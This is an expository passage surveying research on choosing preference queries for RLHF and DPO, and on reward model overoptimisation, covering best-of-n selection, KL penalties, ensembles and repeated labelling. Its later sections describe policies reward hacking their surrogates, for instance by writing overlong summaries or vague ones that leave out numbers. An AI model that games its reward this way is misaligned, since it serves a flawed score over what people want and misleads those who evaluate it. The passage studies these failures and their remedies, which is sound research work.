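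### A tenfold saving on a language model

Asghari and colleagues found that combining on-policy labels with chosen queries greatly reduced the number of labels needed. They trained a nine-billion-parameter Gemma language model using about 200,000 prompts. A simulator based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human preference data answered the queries in place of people, according to the newsletter summary in The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*. The main measure was the win rate, the share of comparisons in which the trained model's response beat the starting model's.

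The experiment compared four algorithms, all with a reward model:

- Offline RLHF collects labels only on responses from the starting model, fits the reward model to them, and then trains the policy.
- Periodic RLHF stops after every 400 batches of queries, trains a new reward model and a new policy on all the labels so far, and takes its next queries from the new policy.
- Online RLHF updates both models after every batch of 64 queries. The current policy writes sixteen responses to each prompt, and the simulator compares two of them, picked at random.
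- Information-directed exploration also updates after every batch, but considers all 120 possible pairs of the sixteen responses. It asks about the pair whose predicted preference varies most across the 100 small heads of its reward model.

With fewer than 20,000 labels, information-directed exploration matched offline RLHF with 200,000. Periodic and online RLHF also outperformed offline RLHF but, as The Weekly Salt notes, did not match information-directed exploration. Online training alone therefore accounts for only part of the tenfold reduction in labels, and the change to information-directed exploration accounts for the rest. Asghari and colleagues plot the win rates of all four algorithms but quantify only the combined reduction.

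Even a precise split would not isolate the effect of query choice. The main head of information-directed exploration's reward model is a small network with two hidden layers, while the other algorithms use a single linear layer. Some of its advantage over online RLHF could come from this better surrogate. The comparison with periodic RLHF has another problem at small label counts. If periodic RLHF also uses batches of 64 queries, its first update comes after 25,600 labels, so at 20,000 labels its labels cover only the starting model's responses.

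One prompt from the experiment shows the query rule's advantage over random selection. It asked the policy to say, without giving reasons, whether a comment about the water in vegetables was positive or negative. The pair of responses with the least variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The pair with the most variance was "positive" and "Neutral", so a label would show which reading of the comment was right. Random selection would sometimes use a label on a pair like the first, and would waste more labels if the policy repeated itself more often.

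The experiment also suggests how much the surrogate itself contributes. For every label in online RLHF, the reward model scores 32 responses, sixteen to the labelled prompt and sixteen to a new one. The policy then learns from up to four different pairs, only one of which the simulator has judged. Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy directly from the labels, without a reward model. Their best version improved somewhat on offline RLHF but was not competitive with online RLHF.

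### Collapse in online training

The win rate of earlier online algorithms rose for a number of batches and then collapsed. A developer can return to a copy of the policy from before the collapse, or delay the collapse with a lower learning rate, but Asghari and colleagues found that both remedies did worse than their own algorithm. A collapse also wastes labels, because new answers no longer improve the policy.

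Their remedy is a small change to the policy update. When the algorithm compares response Y with response Y′, it changes the log-probability of Y in proportion to

p(Y preferred to Y′) − 1/2 + ε,

where p is the surrogate's prediction and ε is a small positive number, the "affirmative nudge". A separate penalty limits how far the policy moves. The algorithm processes each pair in both orders, so Y′ receives a signal too.

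Without the nudge, the signals for Y and Y′ always add up to zero. If the surrogate gives Y a 70% chance of winning, they are +0.2 for Y and −0.2 for Y′. With a nudge of ε = 0.05, chosen here for illustration, they become +0.25 and −0.15. If the surrogate predicts a tie, both responses receive +0.05 instead of zero, and the policy becomes slightly more likely to write either of them again.

Asghari and colleagues show by experiment that the nudge prevents the collapse. The reason is less clear, but a plausible explanation is that making a response less likely does not determine what the policy will write instead. Two responses to the same prompt often share much of their wording, so making the worse one less likely can also make the better one less likely, and the lost probability may go to text that nobody has judged. The nudge counteracts this by favouring text that the policy already writes.

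This cannot be the whole explanation. A constant added to every signal has no effect when averaged over all the responses a policy might write, because the probabilities must still sum to one. Any effect must therefore come from departures from that average. Possible causes include the small number of responses in each update and the algorithm's selection of those with the highest and lowest scores.

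### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues also project that their algorithm would match, with a million labels, what offline RLHF could do with a billion. This gain of 1,000 is an extrapolation. For each algorithm, they fitted a curve of the form

w(n) = 1 − ½ (n/a)^(−b),

where w is the win rate after n labels, a is the number of labels at which the curve passes 50%, and b determines how fast the remaining losses shrink.

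The projection depends heavily on the exponents, b₁ for information-directed exploration and b₂ for offline RLHF. At equal win rates, the gain in labels grows in proportion to n^(b₁/b₂ − 1), where n is the number of labels used by information-directed exploration. A gain of 10 at 20,000 labels can reach 1,000 at a million only if b₁ is about 2.2 times b₂. If the ratio were 1.6, the gain at a million labels would be about 105. The projection also assumes that offline RLHF would follow its curve up to a billion labels, 5,000 times as many as the 200,000 in the measured comparison.

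### When random pairs beat the standard rules

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested the choice of queries separately from on-policy training. For each prompt, they collected one response from each of 30 openly available language models with between half a billion and 671 billion parameters. Each selection rule then picked one pair of responses per prompt. A large language model, Qwen 3 235B, scored the responses from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following, and the response with the higher average score was labelled as preferred.

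They used each resulting dataset to train a reward model and, separately, a policy. For the policy they used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that needs no separate reward model. Given a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, DPO adjusts the policy π to minimise

−log σ(m), with m = β [log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻))].

Here σ is the logistic function, π_ref is the starting policy, and β sets how strongly DPO keeps the new policy close to π_ref. This is the Bradley–Terry model with β log(π/π_ref) in place of the reward, so the policy itself serves as the surrogate reward model.

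Three of the selection rules came from research on duelling bandits, the problem of finding the best of several options through comparisons. Two new rules searched for pairs with a large difference in quality. The table gives the gains over the starting model, which averaged 0.506 across four benchmarks and scored 0.290 on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models.

| Rule | Pair it selects | Mean gain after DPO | Gain on RewardBench 2 |
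|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two responses | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax (bandit) | The pair with the widest range of plausible preferences | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling (bandit) | The best response under each of two random draws of the rewards | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB (bandit) | The response with the best worst case, and its strongest rival | 0.016 | 0.230 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling (new) | The best response under one random draw and the worst under another | 0.127 | 0.312 |
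| DeltaUCB (new) | The pair in which one response has the highest plausible chance of winning | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| MaxMin | The best and worst of all 30, after the judge has scored them all | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| DeltaQwen | A small and a large Qwen model's responses, with the large one's assumed better | 0.137 | 0.100 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.008 in the mean and 0.02 on RewardBench 2 as noise. By that standard, all three bandit rules did worse than choosing pairs at random for DPO, and both new rules did far better. For reward models, InfoMax beat random choice by 0.019, which is just within the noise, while the other two bandit rules did clearly worse than random choice. The new rules again beat random choice, by 0.034 and 0.061.

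The two Thompson methods differ by a single reversal, but their results after DPO were more than 0.1 apart. Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB found good responses, as designed, but then compared strong responses with each other, which left DPO with little contrast to learn from.

The number of labels saved also depended on what Melikidze and colleagues trained. A policy trained with DPO on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by either new rule did better than one trained with DPO on 60,000 random pairs, a saving of at least five-sixths. A reward model needed about 40,000 chosen pairs to match one trained on the complete dataset without active selection, a saving of only about a third.

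More than half of double reversed Thompson sampling's lead over random pairs came from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges the answers. But the method also led on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems whose answers can be checked without a judge, gaining 0.055 compared with 0.024 for random pairs.

Random pairs also did much better when Melikidze and colleagues replaced DPO with two related training methods, IPO and SimPO, but only with large datasets. The new rules remained among the best and needed far fewer pairs. DeltaQwen, which had the highest mean after DPO, dropped sharply.

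### Why the two studies can both be right

In Asghari and colleagues' experiment, labels correct the surrogate, which then trains the policy on unlabelled responses. A query adds little if the surrogate can already predict its answer. In DPO, the policy trains directly on the labelled pair, so a label may still be useful even if a reward model could confidently predict it, because the policy may not yet have learned to write the better response.

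In DPO, the size of each pair's update to the policy is proportional to σ(−m). At the start of training, the policy equals π_ref, so m is zero and every pair has the same weight of 0.5, however predictable its label. If a judge picks the better response with probability p, a correct label moves the policy in the right direction and a wrong one moves it in the opposite direction, so the average update is proportional to 0.5p − 0.5(1 − p) = p − 0.5. This is 0.05 for a close pair with p = 0.55 and 0.45, nine times as much, for a clear pair with p = 0.95. Yet the clear pair has an information gain of zero if all the reward models already agree that p = 0.95.

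DeltaQwen uses no labels at all. It assumes that a response from a 32-billion-parameter model is better than one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. Asking a judge to compare these pairs would yield almost no information, yet training on them with DPO gave the best mean result. They were also by far the worst data for training a reward model, which has to judge many kinds of response, not only tell one Qwen model from another.

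The candidate responses also differed. Asghari and colleagues chose among sixteen responses from a single model, which seldom differ in quality as much as the outputs of a tiny model and a huge one. Their rule could therefore use its queries on differences in meaning. Melikidze and colleagues' pool varied greatly in quality, and a rule that ignored this variation lost the pool's main advantage.

The two information-seeking rules have similar aims but measure uncertainty differently. Asghari and colleagues measure disagreement on predicted preferences, where a constant added to all of one head's scores cancels out. InfoMax, as Melikidze and colleagues implement it, first computes a range for each response separately, so it can count such constants as uncertainty about the preference. A training penalty that centres the rewards near zero reduces this problem, but the rule still doesn't account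 for whether the errors in the two rewards are correlated.

A large gap in quality does not guarantee a useful pair either. Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs* that selecting pairs only by the gap in their scores leads to significantly worse results, because the policy may already have learned the preference. The weight σ(−m) falls from 0.5 at m = 0 to 0.05 at m = 3, so training on a pair the policy has already learned changes it little.

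Melikidze and colleagues built each dataset before training on it, so their rules chose the pairs before any policy had learned from them. In online training, a rule has to account for what the policy has already learned, so Zhang and colleagues estimate how strongly each pair would change the current policy. Their method cuts the computation needed to generate responses and train to about a third, but this is not a saving in human labels.

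### Random selection as a baseline

Random queries from the current policy already benefit from on-policy data, and they need no uncertainty estimate. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares random queries with active selection in online DPO, where the policy generates new pairs throughout training. Its active rule first selects the prompts on which the policy's responses are least predictable, then chooses the pairs of responses to those prompts with the largest difference in β log(π/π_ref), the reward implied by the policy.

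They tested models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on harmlessness, helpfulness and instruction following, and found no consistent advantage for active selection. When GPT-5-mini judged the harmlessness task, random selection had the higher win rate for all three policies tested:

| Policy | Win rate, random pairs | Win rate, active pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.855 | 0.785 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.851 | 0.664 |
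| Gemma-2B | 0.685 | 0.651 |

Active selection preserved the policies' scores on general benchmarks slightly better in these runs. It helped most with the smaller Gemma model and weaker judges, where some policies trained on random pairs lost much of their general ability. With the safety reward model Beaver as the judge, Gemma's benchmark accuracy fell by an average of 9.6 percentage points with random pairs and did not fall with actively selected pairs. The standard deviation across the three random runs was 15.9 points, so the average reflects occasional collapse more than a consistent loss across runs.

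This protection made each training cycle about 20 times longer. Selecting queries and updating the policy took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds with random selection. Oh and colleagues tested only one active rule, and their largest model had 7 billion parameters. DPO has no separate surrogate, so their result is also weak evidence about systems in which chosen labels improve a reward model that then scores thousands of other responses.

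Theory gives reasons to expect random on-policy queries to do well. Kang (2026) studies greedy methods, which train on the current best estimate and add no deliberate exploration. If success is measured only by the response the policy ranks highest, the total regret of greedy online RLHF and online DPO stays below a constant, however long training continues. More exploration could then save only a limited amount.

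The case for active exploration is strongest when the policy rarely writes the best response. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, point out that random sampling may never show such a response to a judge. Several earlier methods added a bonus to make the reward model overrate unfamiliar responses. Li and colleagues prove that under the usual KL penalty, the reward model leads to the same policies with or without this bonus. With some other penalties, the bonus favours responses that the starting model already writes often. Their corrected bonus generally did better than random on-policy sampling.

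A method that favors uncertain responses can still ask about the wrong pairs. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) gives an example with three responses, where A has a reward of 1 and B and C have rewards of 0. The algorithm measures uncertainty relative to A. Because it has little information about B and C, it keeps generating both and asking the judge to compare them, which reveals nothing about how either compares with A.

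Li and Yan prove that, with probability at least 16%, this algorithm stays at least 0.5 short of the best policy for up to e^(R/β)/2 rounds. R is the largest reward the algorithm considers possible, and β is the strength of the KL penalty. If R/β is 10, that is about 11,000 rounds. Their alternative compares a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, so each comparison directly tests whether the latest change was an improvement. The guarantee for this method covers a fixed set of responses to a single prompt.

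Positive results for active selection mostly come from studies in which the labels train a surrogate or a ranking. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), an agent that fitted a reward model while choosing its queries could reach high performance with far fewer queries. The paper compared random sampling with three other rules: favouring responses with high predicted rewards, maximising information, and double Thompson sampling. Double Thompson sampling did best, although it was worse than random sampling in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. The purpose of the surrogate may explain the difference. A surrogate that has to identify the best response benefits from comparisons between strong candidates, whereas DPO and RewardBench 2 also require examples of weak responses.

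*Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) combines the format of a Swiss chess tournament, in which players with similar results meet in each round, with an approximate measure of information gain. It reports that this method is significantly better than all the others tested when labels are scarce. Close contests are useful because a contest between the strongest and weakest candidates would have a predictable result, so judging it would reveal little about people's preferences.

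The gain from choosing queries also depends on the type of surrogate. In their simulated control tasks, Zhou and Bıyık measured how fast each method learned by the area under its curve of prediction quality. Choosing queries by information gain rather than at random raised this score by 0.12 for the ensemble, 0.04 for the Laplace approximation, 0.03 for the method that samples the last layer's weights and a statistically insignificant 0.01 for the Kalman filter. It slightly lowered the score for dropout.

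When both used chosen queries, the filter scored 0.05 higher than the ensemble. This implies that the filter with random queries still scored about 0.04 higher than the ensemble with chosen queries, so a better surrogate saved more labels than a better query rule. The choice of rule also mattered. Disagreement and entropy are simpler to compute, but information gain was the only acquisition function that did not perform significantly worse than random queries with any of the five methods.

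### Models in place of human raters

Language models answered the queries in the experiments of Asghari, Melikidze, Oh and their colleagues. One reason is that human labelling is slow. If a person needs a minute to read and compare two responses, labelling 60,000 pairs for each of eight selection rules would take 8,000 hours. A model also gives the same answer to the same question, which makes it easier to attribute a difference in results to the selection rule.

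This consistency may exaggerate the savings. People disagree with one another, and a person may give different answers to the same close comparison on different days. The judge in *ActiveUltraFeedback* scores each response separately and picks the one with the higher average, so even a tiny difference produces a clear answer. This favours rules that select close pairs, but the bandit rules still did worse than random selection. With human raters, pairs with a large gap might have a greater advantage, because people make fewer mistakes on them.

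The direction of the effect is harder to predict for the rule used by Asghari and colleagues, which selects pairs on which the reward heads disagree. These pairs may differ in meaning, which makes the choice easier, or in some detail that a human rater would need time to check. A simulator takes the same time for both. If the chosen comparisons took people twice as long as random ones, a tenfold saving in labels would be a fivefold saving in working time.

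A simulator's errors can also look like success. If the simulator slightly favors confident answers even when they are wrong, a policy that quickly learns this preference will win more of the simulator's comparisons, and the experiment will count that as efficient learning. The Weekly Salt raises a related concern about *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, which relies on a single simulator for its evaluation and has no new human labels. Benchmarks with checkable answers, such as the mathematics problems in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, provide some protection.

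The choice of judge can change which rule appears better. In Oh and colleagues' experiments on the harmlessness task with Gemma, active selection had a win rate of 0.759 and random selection 0.549 when Beaver was the judge. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, the win rates were 0.651 for active selection and 0.685 for random. Each figure is an average of only three runs, and the runs judged by Beaver varied widely.

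There is much less evidence from real raters, and it is mixed. Chosen queries did better in the 2020 mini-golf study, in which ten people answered, but Gleave and Irving found no benefit on human comparisons of summaries. None of the five methods that Zhou and Bıyık tested predicted crowd workers' answers well, probably because the workers' preferences differed from one another, which a simulator with a single reward function leaves out. Melikidze and colleagues plan to add an interface for collecting human answers.

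## When the policy exploits the surrogate's errors

The fifth premise of active reward learning is that the surrogate stays accurate on the behaviour the policy learns. Training makes this less likely because it favours behaviour with a high predicted reward, which may be good or merely overrated by the surrogate.

### Selection without any training

Picking the top-scoring answer from a batch is enough to exploit the surrogate's errors. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers to a prompt and the surrogate selects the one with the highest score. Suppose n is 100 and the true rewards follow a standard normal distribution. Each score is the true reward plus an independent standard normal error. The errors average zero, so the surrogate has no bias.

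The highest of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.5, so a perfect surrogate would select an answer worth 2.5 on average. True reward and error contribute equally to the variation in this surrogate's scores. The scores therefore vary more than true rewards by a factor of √2, and the top score averages about 3.5. On average, half of that is error, so the selected answer is worth only about 1.8.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. If V is the variance of the true reward, W is the variance of the error and both average zero, then

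E[true reward | score s] = s · V / (V + W).

By this formula, adding candidates always raises the expected true reward. With 10,000 answers, the top score averages about 5.4 and the selected answer's true reward averages about 2.7. The surrogate now overestimates the selected answer by about 2.7, up from 1.8, but the true reward has risen by the same amount.

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues call the shortfall in this example regressional Goodhart. Regressional Goodhart alone does not explain overoptimisation, in which the true reward falls. They attribute overoptimisation mainly to extremal Goodhart, the failure of the surrogate on behaviour unlike its training data. The earlier example of the overlong summaries, which three reward models all overrated, is a case of extremal Goodhart.

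### How the true reward rises and falls

To measure the fall, Gao and colleagues needed far more judgements than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the response it scored higher as the preferred one. They held out a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained surrogates with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each surrogate, by best-of-n sampling or by reinforcement learning, while tracking the true reward with the gold model.

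Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. The true reward, measured from its starting level, followed

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d).

The coefficient α describes the early gain, and β describes how fast the surrogate's errors reduce that gain. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so each distance corresponds to a value of n, the number of candidates. The curve below uses α = 1 and β = 0.25, chosen here for illustration.

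| Distance d | Candidates n | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 147 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 24 million | 0 |

The peak is at d = α/(2β), and the curve returns to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates. It then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

In reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain disappears at about 2.7 times that distance. The coefficients for the two methods were fitted separately, and distances are not comparable between the methods. Reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence for the same gain, so a KL limit that suits one method is a poor guide to the right limit for the other.

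Larger surrogates had smaller values of β, and more labels also led to higher true rewards. But with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, surrogates of every size were hardly better than chance. Training a surrogate on the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not help, whereas training it on 8,000 different ones did. A policy with six billion parameters gained less from optimisation than the smaller one because it started from a higher level, but its true reward peaked at almost the same distance.

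One prompt in the study was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten candidates, the surrogate selected "A sponge", which had a surrogate score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With 100, it selected an answer about a tornado, with a surrogate score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000, it selected an answer about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the correct answer's. The smooth curves average over many such prompts. The pothole answer's score also shows that the gold model makes errors, so these experiments measure how the surrogate departs from its labeller, but not any gap between the labeller and what people want.

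### What later studies confirmed and changed

The true reward can also rise and then fall without a separate surrogate. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to methods such as DPO, using win rates judged by GPT-4 as the true reward. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, but a quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well. The general shape is therefore better established than the logarithm in the formula. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the true reward can begin to fall before training completes one pass through the preference data.

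Mathematics problems provide a true reward that does not depend on another model's scores. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found that the accuracy of ordinary best-of-n sampling on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, first rose and then fell as the number of candidates grew. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which this decline is inevitable.

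Results on robots are more mixed. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, had a policy propose several short movements for a simulated arm and used a physics simulator to score them for progress and safety. They deliberately added errors to the scoring simulator only. Over 60 tasks, going from 1 to 75 candidates raised the share of attempts completed safely from 43.8% to 49.8% with an accurate scorer and to 47.0% with the faulty ones. More search still helped on average, but the errors removed about half of the benefit.

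Some tasks got worse with more candidates. In one group of tasks that tested safety around people, the scorer's simulated arm responded too strongly to commands, and safe completion fell from 82% (41 of 50 attempts) with 30 candidates to 70% (35 of 50) with 75. Khattar and colleagues picked out this group because it showed the effect clearly.

#### The value of more labels

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true rewards of possible responses are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ, and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If the surrogate learns from M comparisons and the policy may move by a KL divergence of at most K, the gain in true reward cannot exceed

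σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The second term arises because M comparisons can involve at most 2M responses. The labels provide no information about the rest, so the policy can do no better than the best relevant response among those 2M. The expected maximum of n normal draws grows only as the square root of log n.

More labels therefore help very little once there are many of them. If the gain is proportional to √log M, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises it by about 12%. A query rule that cuts the number of labels tenfold saves a lot of work, but using the rule to get ten times as much information from the original number of labels would improve the best attainable policy only modestly.

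The bound also suggests that K should grow in line with log(pM). For best-of-n, this means increasing the number of candidates roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. A smaller K misses some of the available gain, and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

In the experiments, a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 comparisons for surrogates with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The peak true reward was close to linear in √log M, even when noise made a third of the labels differ from the gold model's ranking. For the smallest surrogate, log M fitted almost as well as √log M. Aouad and colleagues located each peak by measuring the gold reward, which a developer outside a simulation cannot do.

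The gain in reward does not always grow with the square root of the KL divergence either. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* proves that when a policy is optimal for a given reward and KL penalty, its gain in that reward equals the strength of the penalty times the sum of the KL divergences in both directions between the old and new policies. If the rewards are normally distributed, this gain is proportional to the square root of the KL divergence. In tests on summarisation and safety, best-of-n came close to the theoretical limit, while DPO and two reinforcement learning algorithms fell well short.

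### Low training error and a bad policy

Developers usually check a surrogate by its error on held-out judgements, but this error can be low even when the policy that relies on the surrogate fails. Suppose a robot can choose from 1,000 grasps. Half are good, with a true reward of 1, and half are bad, with a true reward of 0. The surrogate scores 999 of them exactly right but gives one bad grasp a score of 2. A policy that maximises the surrogate's score will always choose that grasp and get a true reward of 0.

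The surrogate's average error over all the grasps is 0.002, and it misranks only 500 of the 499,500 pairs, about one in a thousand. Yet a policy that maximises the predicted reward will choose the overrated grasp every time and earn nothing, while choosing at random would earn 0.5 on average.

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) relates the surrogate's average error over the distribution of the labelled data to the policy's regret, its shortfall from the best achievable true reward. The paper proves that a small enough error guarantees low regret if the data give some probability to every action in every state. But the error has to be small compared with the probability of the rarest behaviour. The paper also proves that for any fixed error above zero, there are data distributions under which a surrogate stays within that error and its best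 policy still has high regret.

Collecting more varied data does not always solve the problem. If there are more than 500 bad behaviours with nothing in common, at least one must receive less than 0.2% of the labels, however a developer divides them. A surrogate can greatly overrate that behaviour and still have an average error of only a fraction of a per cent. The theorem shows that a low average error cannot by itself rule out a bad policy, although it concerns the worst surrogate that the error permits, and an actual surrogate may be much better.

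*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found in experiments that reward models with high accuracy on responses from a standard dataset but low accuracy on the policy's own responses trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. Even accuracy on both kinds of response did not reliably predict how much a policy would improve. The spread of the rewards also mattered, because a policy learns slowly from a surrogate that gives nearly the same score to all of the policy's responses. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) notes that several earlier evaluations had found that a more accurate reward model does not necessarily produce a better policy.

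### KL penalties

The most common remedy subtracts λ times the KL divergence from the predicted reward, so that the policy stays near behaviour the surrogate has seen. The best policy under this penalty multiplies the initial probability of each behaviour by exp(predicted reward/λ) and rescales the results to add up to one. For the robot with 1,000 grasps, starting from a random choice, this gives:

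| Penalty λ | Share of the overrated grasp | Predicted reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 1.3% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| 0.3 | 5.1% | 1.02 | 0.92 |
| 0.2 | 22.8% | 1.22 | 0.77 |
| 0.1 | 97.8% | 1.98 | 0.02 |

So a single error is enough to produce the whole overoptimisation curve. With a well-chosen λ, the policy gains most of the available reward even though the surrogate is wrong. But the predicted reward keeps rising after the true reward peaks, so it can't be used to decide where to stop.

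The steep fall between 0.3 and 0.1 fits the theory. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* proves that a small surrogate error on the initial policy's outputs keeps the loss of true reward small, but the constant in this guarantee can be as large as exp(2m/λ)/λ, where m is the largest absolute reward. With m = 1, that is about 7 at λ = 1, about 109 at λ = 0.5 and nearly five billion at λ = 0.1. These are worst cases, but they explain how a surrogate that is safe under one penalty can be useless under a weaker one.

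Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked much like stopping early. Training ended at a smaller distance, but the true reward at any given distance was no higher than without the penalty. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings. In the robot experiments, Khattar and colleagues tried a related remedy, choosing among the 75 candidates at random with probabilities that increased with the score. The best setting differed between types of error, and with the over-responsive scorer it raised safe completion over all 60 tasks from 47.8% to 52.2%.

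#### When the penalty fails

A KL penalty discourages the policy from producing rare behaviour often, but it barely affects behaviour that stays rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this becomes a problem when the surrogate's errors have heavy tails, meaning that enormous errors are uncommon but not extremely so.

Suppose the surrogate gives a worthless answer a score of 1,000, and the initial policy produces that answer once in a million responses. A new policy that produces it 1% of the time gains 10 points of average predicted reward, at a KL divergence of 0.08 from the initial policy. If another worthless answer has a score of a million and an initial probability of one in a trillion, a policy that produces it once in 100,000 responses also gains 10 points, at a divergence of 0.00015. With more extreme errors, the policy can gain any amount of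 predicted reward while staying arbitrarily close to the initial policy, and its true reward hardly changes.

With light tails, extreme scores are so rare that making them more common always carries a substantial penalty. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are also independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes the true reward grow without bound.

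They tested two open reward models and found that the scores mostly looked light-tailed. A search for high-scoring text found nothing that would raise the average score much at a small KL divergence. Using the best text it found for 1% of answers would have raised the average score by less than 0.03 at a KL divergence of about 13. But real errors are probably not independent of the true reward, so even light tails do not guarantee that the penalty will work. Gao and colleagues' curves fell even though their surrogates were similar in design to these models.

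### Cautious scoring with ensembles

A KL penalty treats all departures from the initial policy alike, including the ones that make it better. Cautious scoring instead marks down behaviour on which an ensemble disagrees. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores of k reward models:

- the mean, (1/k) Σ Rᵢ
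- the worst case, min Rᵢ
- the mean minus a penalty, mean(Rᵢ) − c · Var(Rᵢ).

Suppose three models score one answer 2, 2 and 2, and another 5, 3 and 1. The second answer has the higher mean, 3 to 2. The first has the higher worst-case score, 2 to 1, and the higher penalised mean with c = 0.5, 2 to 1.67. If the score of 5 is an error, ranking by the worst case or the penalised mean prevents it from putting the second answer first.

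Coste and colleagues used Gao and colleagues' design with five surrogates per ensemble. They also ran a version in which a quarter of the labels were wrong, to imitate disagreement among people. With best-of-n sampling, the ensembles reached a final true reward up to about 30% higher than a single surrogate did, and up to about 75% higher with the noisy labels. Neither cautious rule showed overoptimisation with up to 12,500 candidates, but the plain mean did on noisy labels.

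In reinforcement learning, which moves the policy further, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it with no noticeable loss of performance. A single surrogate needed a penalty twenty times as strong to eliminate it, and the policy ended with a clearly lower true reward.

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion with human preference data. When an ensemble of separately pretrained reward models chose the best of several summaries, its choice beat the initial policy's summary 90% of the time. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble fine-tuned from one pretrained model and 85.3% for a single reward model. Ensembles also helped in reinforcement learning, but the true reward still fell in some runs.

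The remaining failures came from errors that all the ensemble members shared. The policy overused lists, and training for better summaries also roughly doubled their length, although the summaries people preferred were only slightly longer than the ones they rejected. Training for factual accuracy instead made summaries shorter and led them to leave out numbers, since a vague summary contains less that could be wrong. Every member rewarded these changes, so a cautious rule that penalises disagreement could not prevent them.

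The amount of reward hacking measured depended on the judge. Eisenstein and colleagues used two judges: a large reward model trained on the same preferences as the surrogates, and a general language model that was not trained on them. They found more reward hacking with the second. A judge that shares training data with the surrogate can therefore make a remedy for reward hacking look more effective than it is.

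Some cautious methods measure unfamiliarity directly. *From Curiosity to Caution* trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses, then lowers the score of any response where the network predicts poorly. With this penalty, accuracy on GSM8K kept improving as the number of candidates grew. Such a method can catch an unfamiliar answer that every member of an ensemble overrates, but it can also penalize an answer that is unfamiliar because it is unusually good.

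### Fresh labels on current behaviour

KL penalties and cautious scoring leave the surrogate's errors in place. New labels can correct them. Christiano and colleagues' experiment with all questions asked before training had already shown that early labels are not enough, and Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit of renewing them. If training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new surrogate for each, the true reward should be

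R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

With α = 1, β = 0.5 and d = 4, a single round would give 1.2 and four rounds would give 4. The prediction assumes that the coefficients stay the same in every round and that distances add up. It must fail for very large k, because the predicted reward grows without limit as k increases. Fresh labels don't change the α term, and that term includes the loss from selecting on random error.

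In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested repeated labelling over four rounds. In each round, a seven-billion-parameter gold model compared the current policy's responses to 1,000 prompts, a new surrogate learned from the comparisons, and reinforcement learning produced the next policy. After one round, the true reward fell below its starting level once the KL divergence exceeded about 200, but after four rounds it stayed positive at such divergences.

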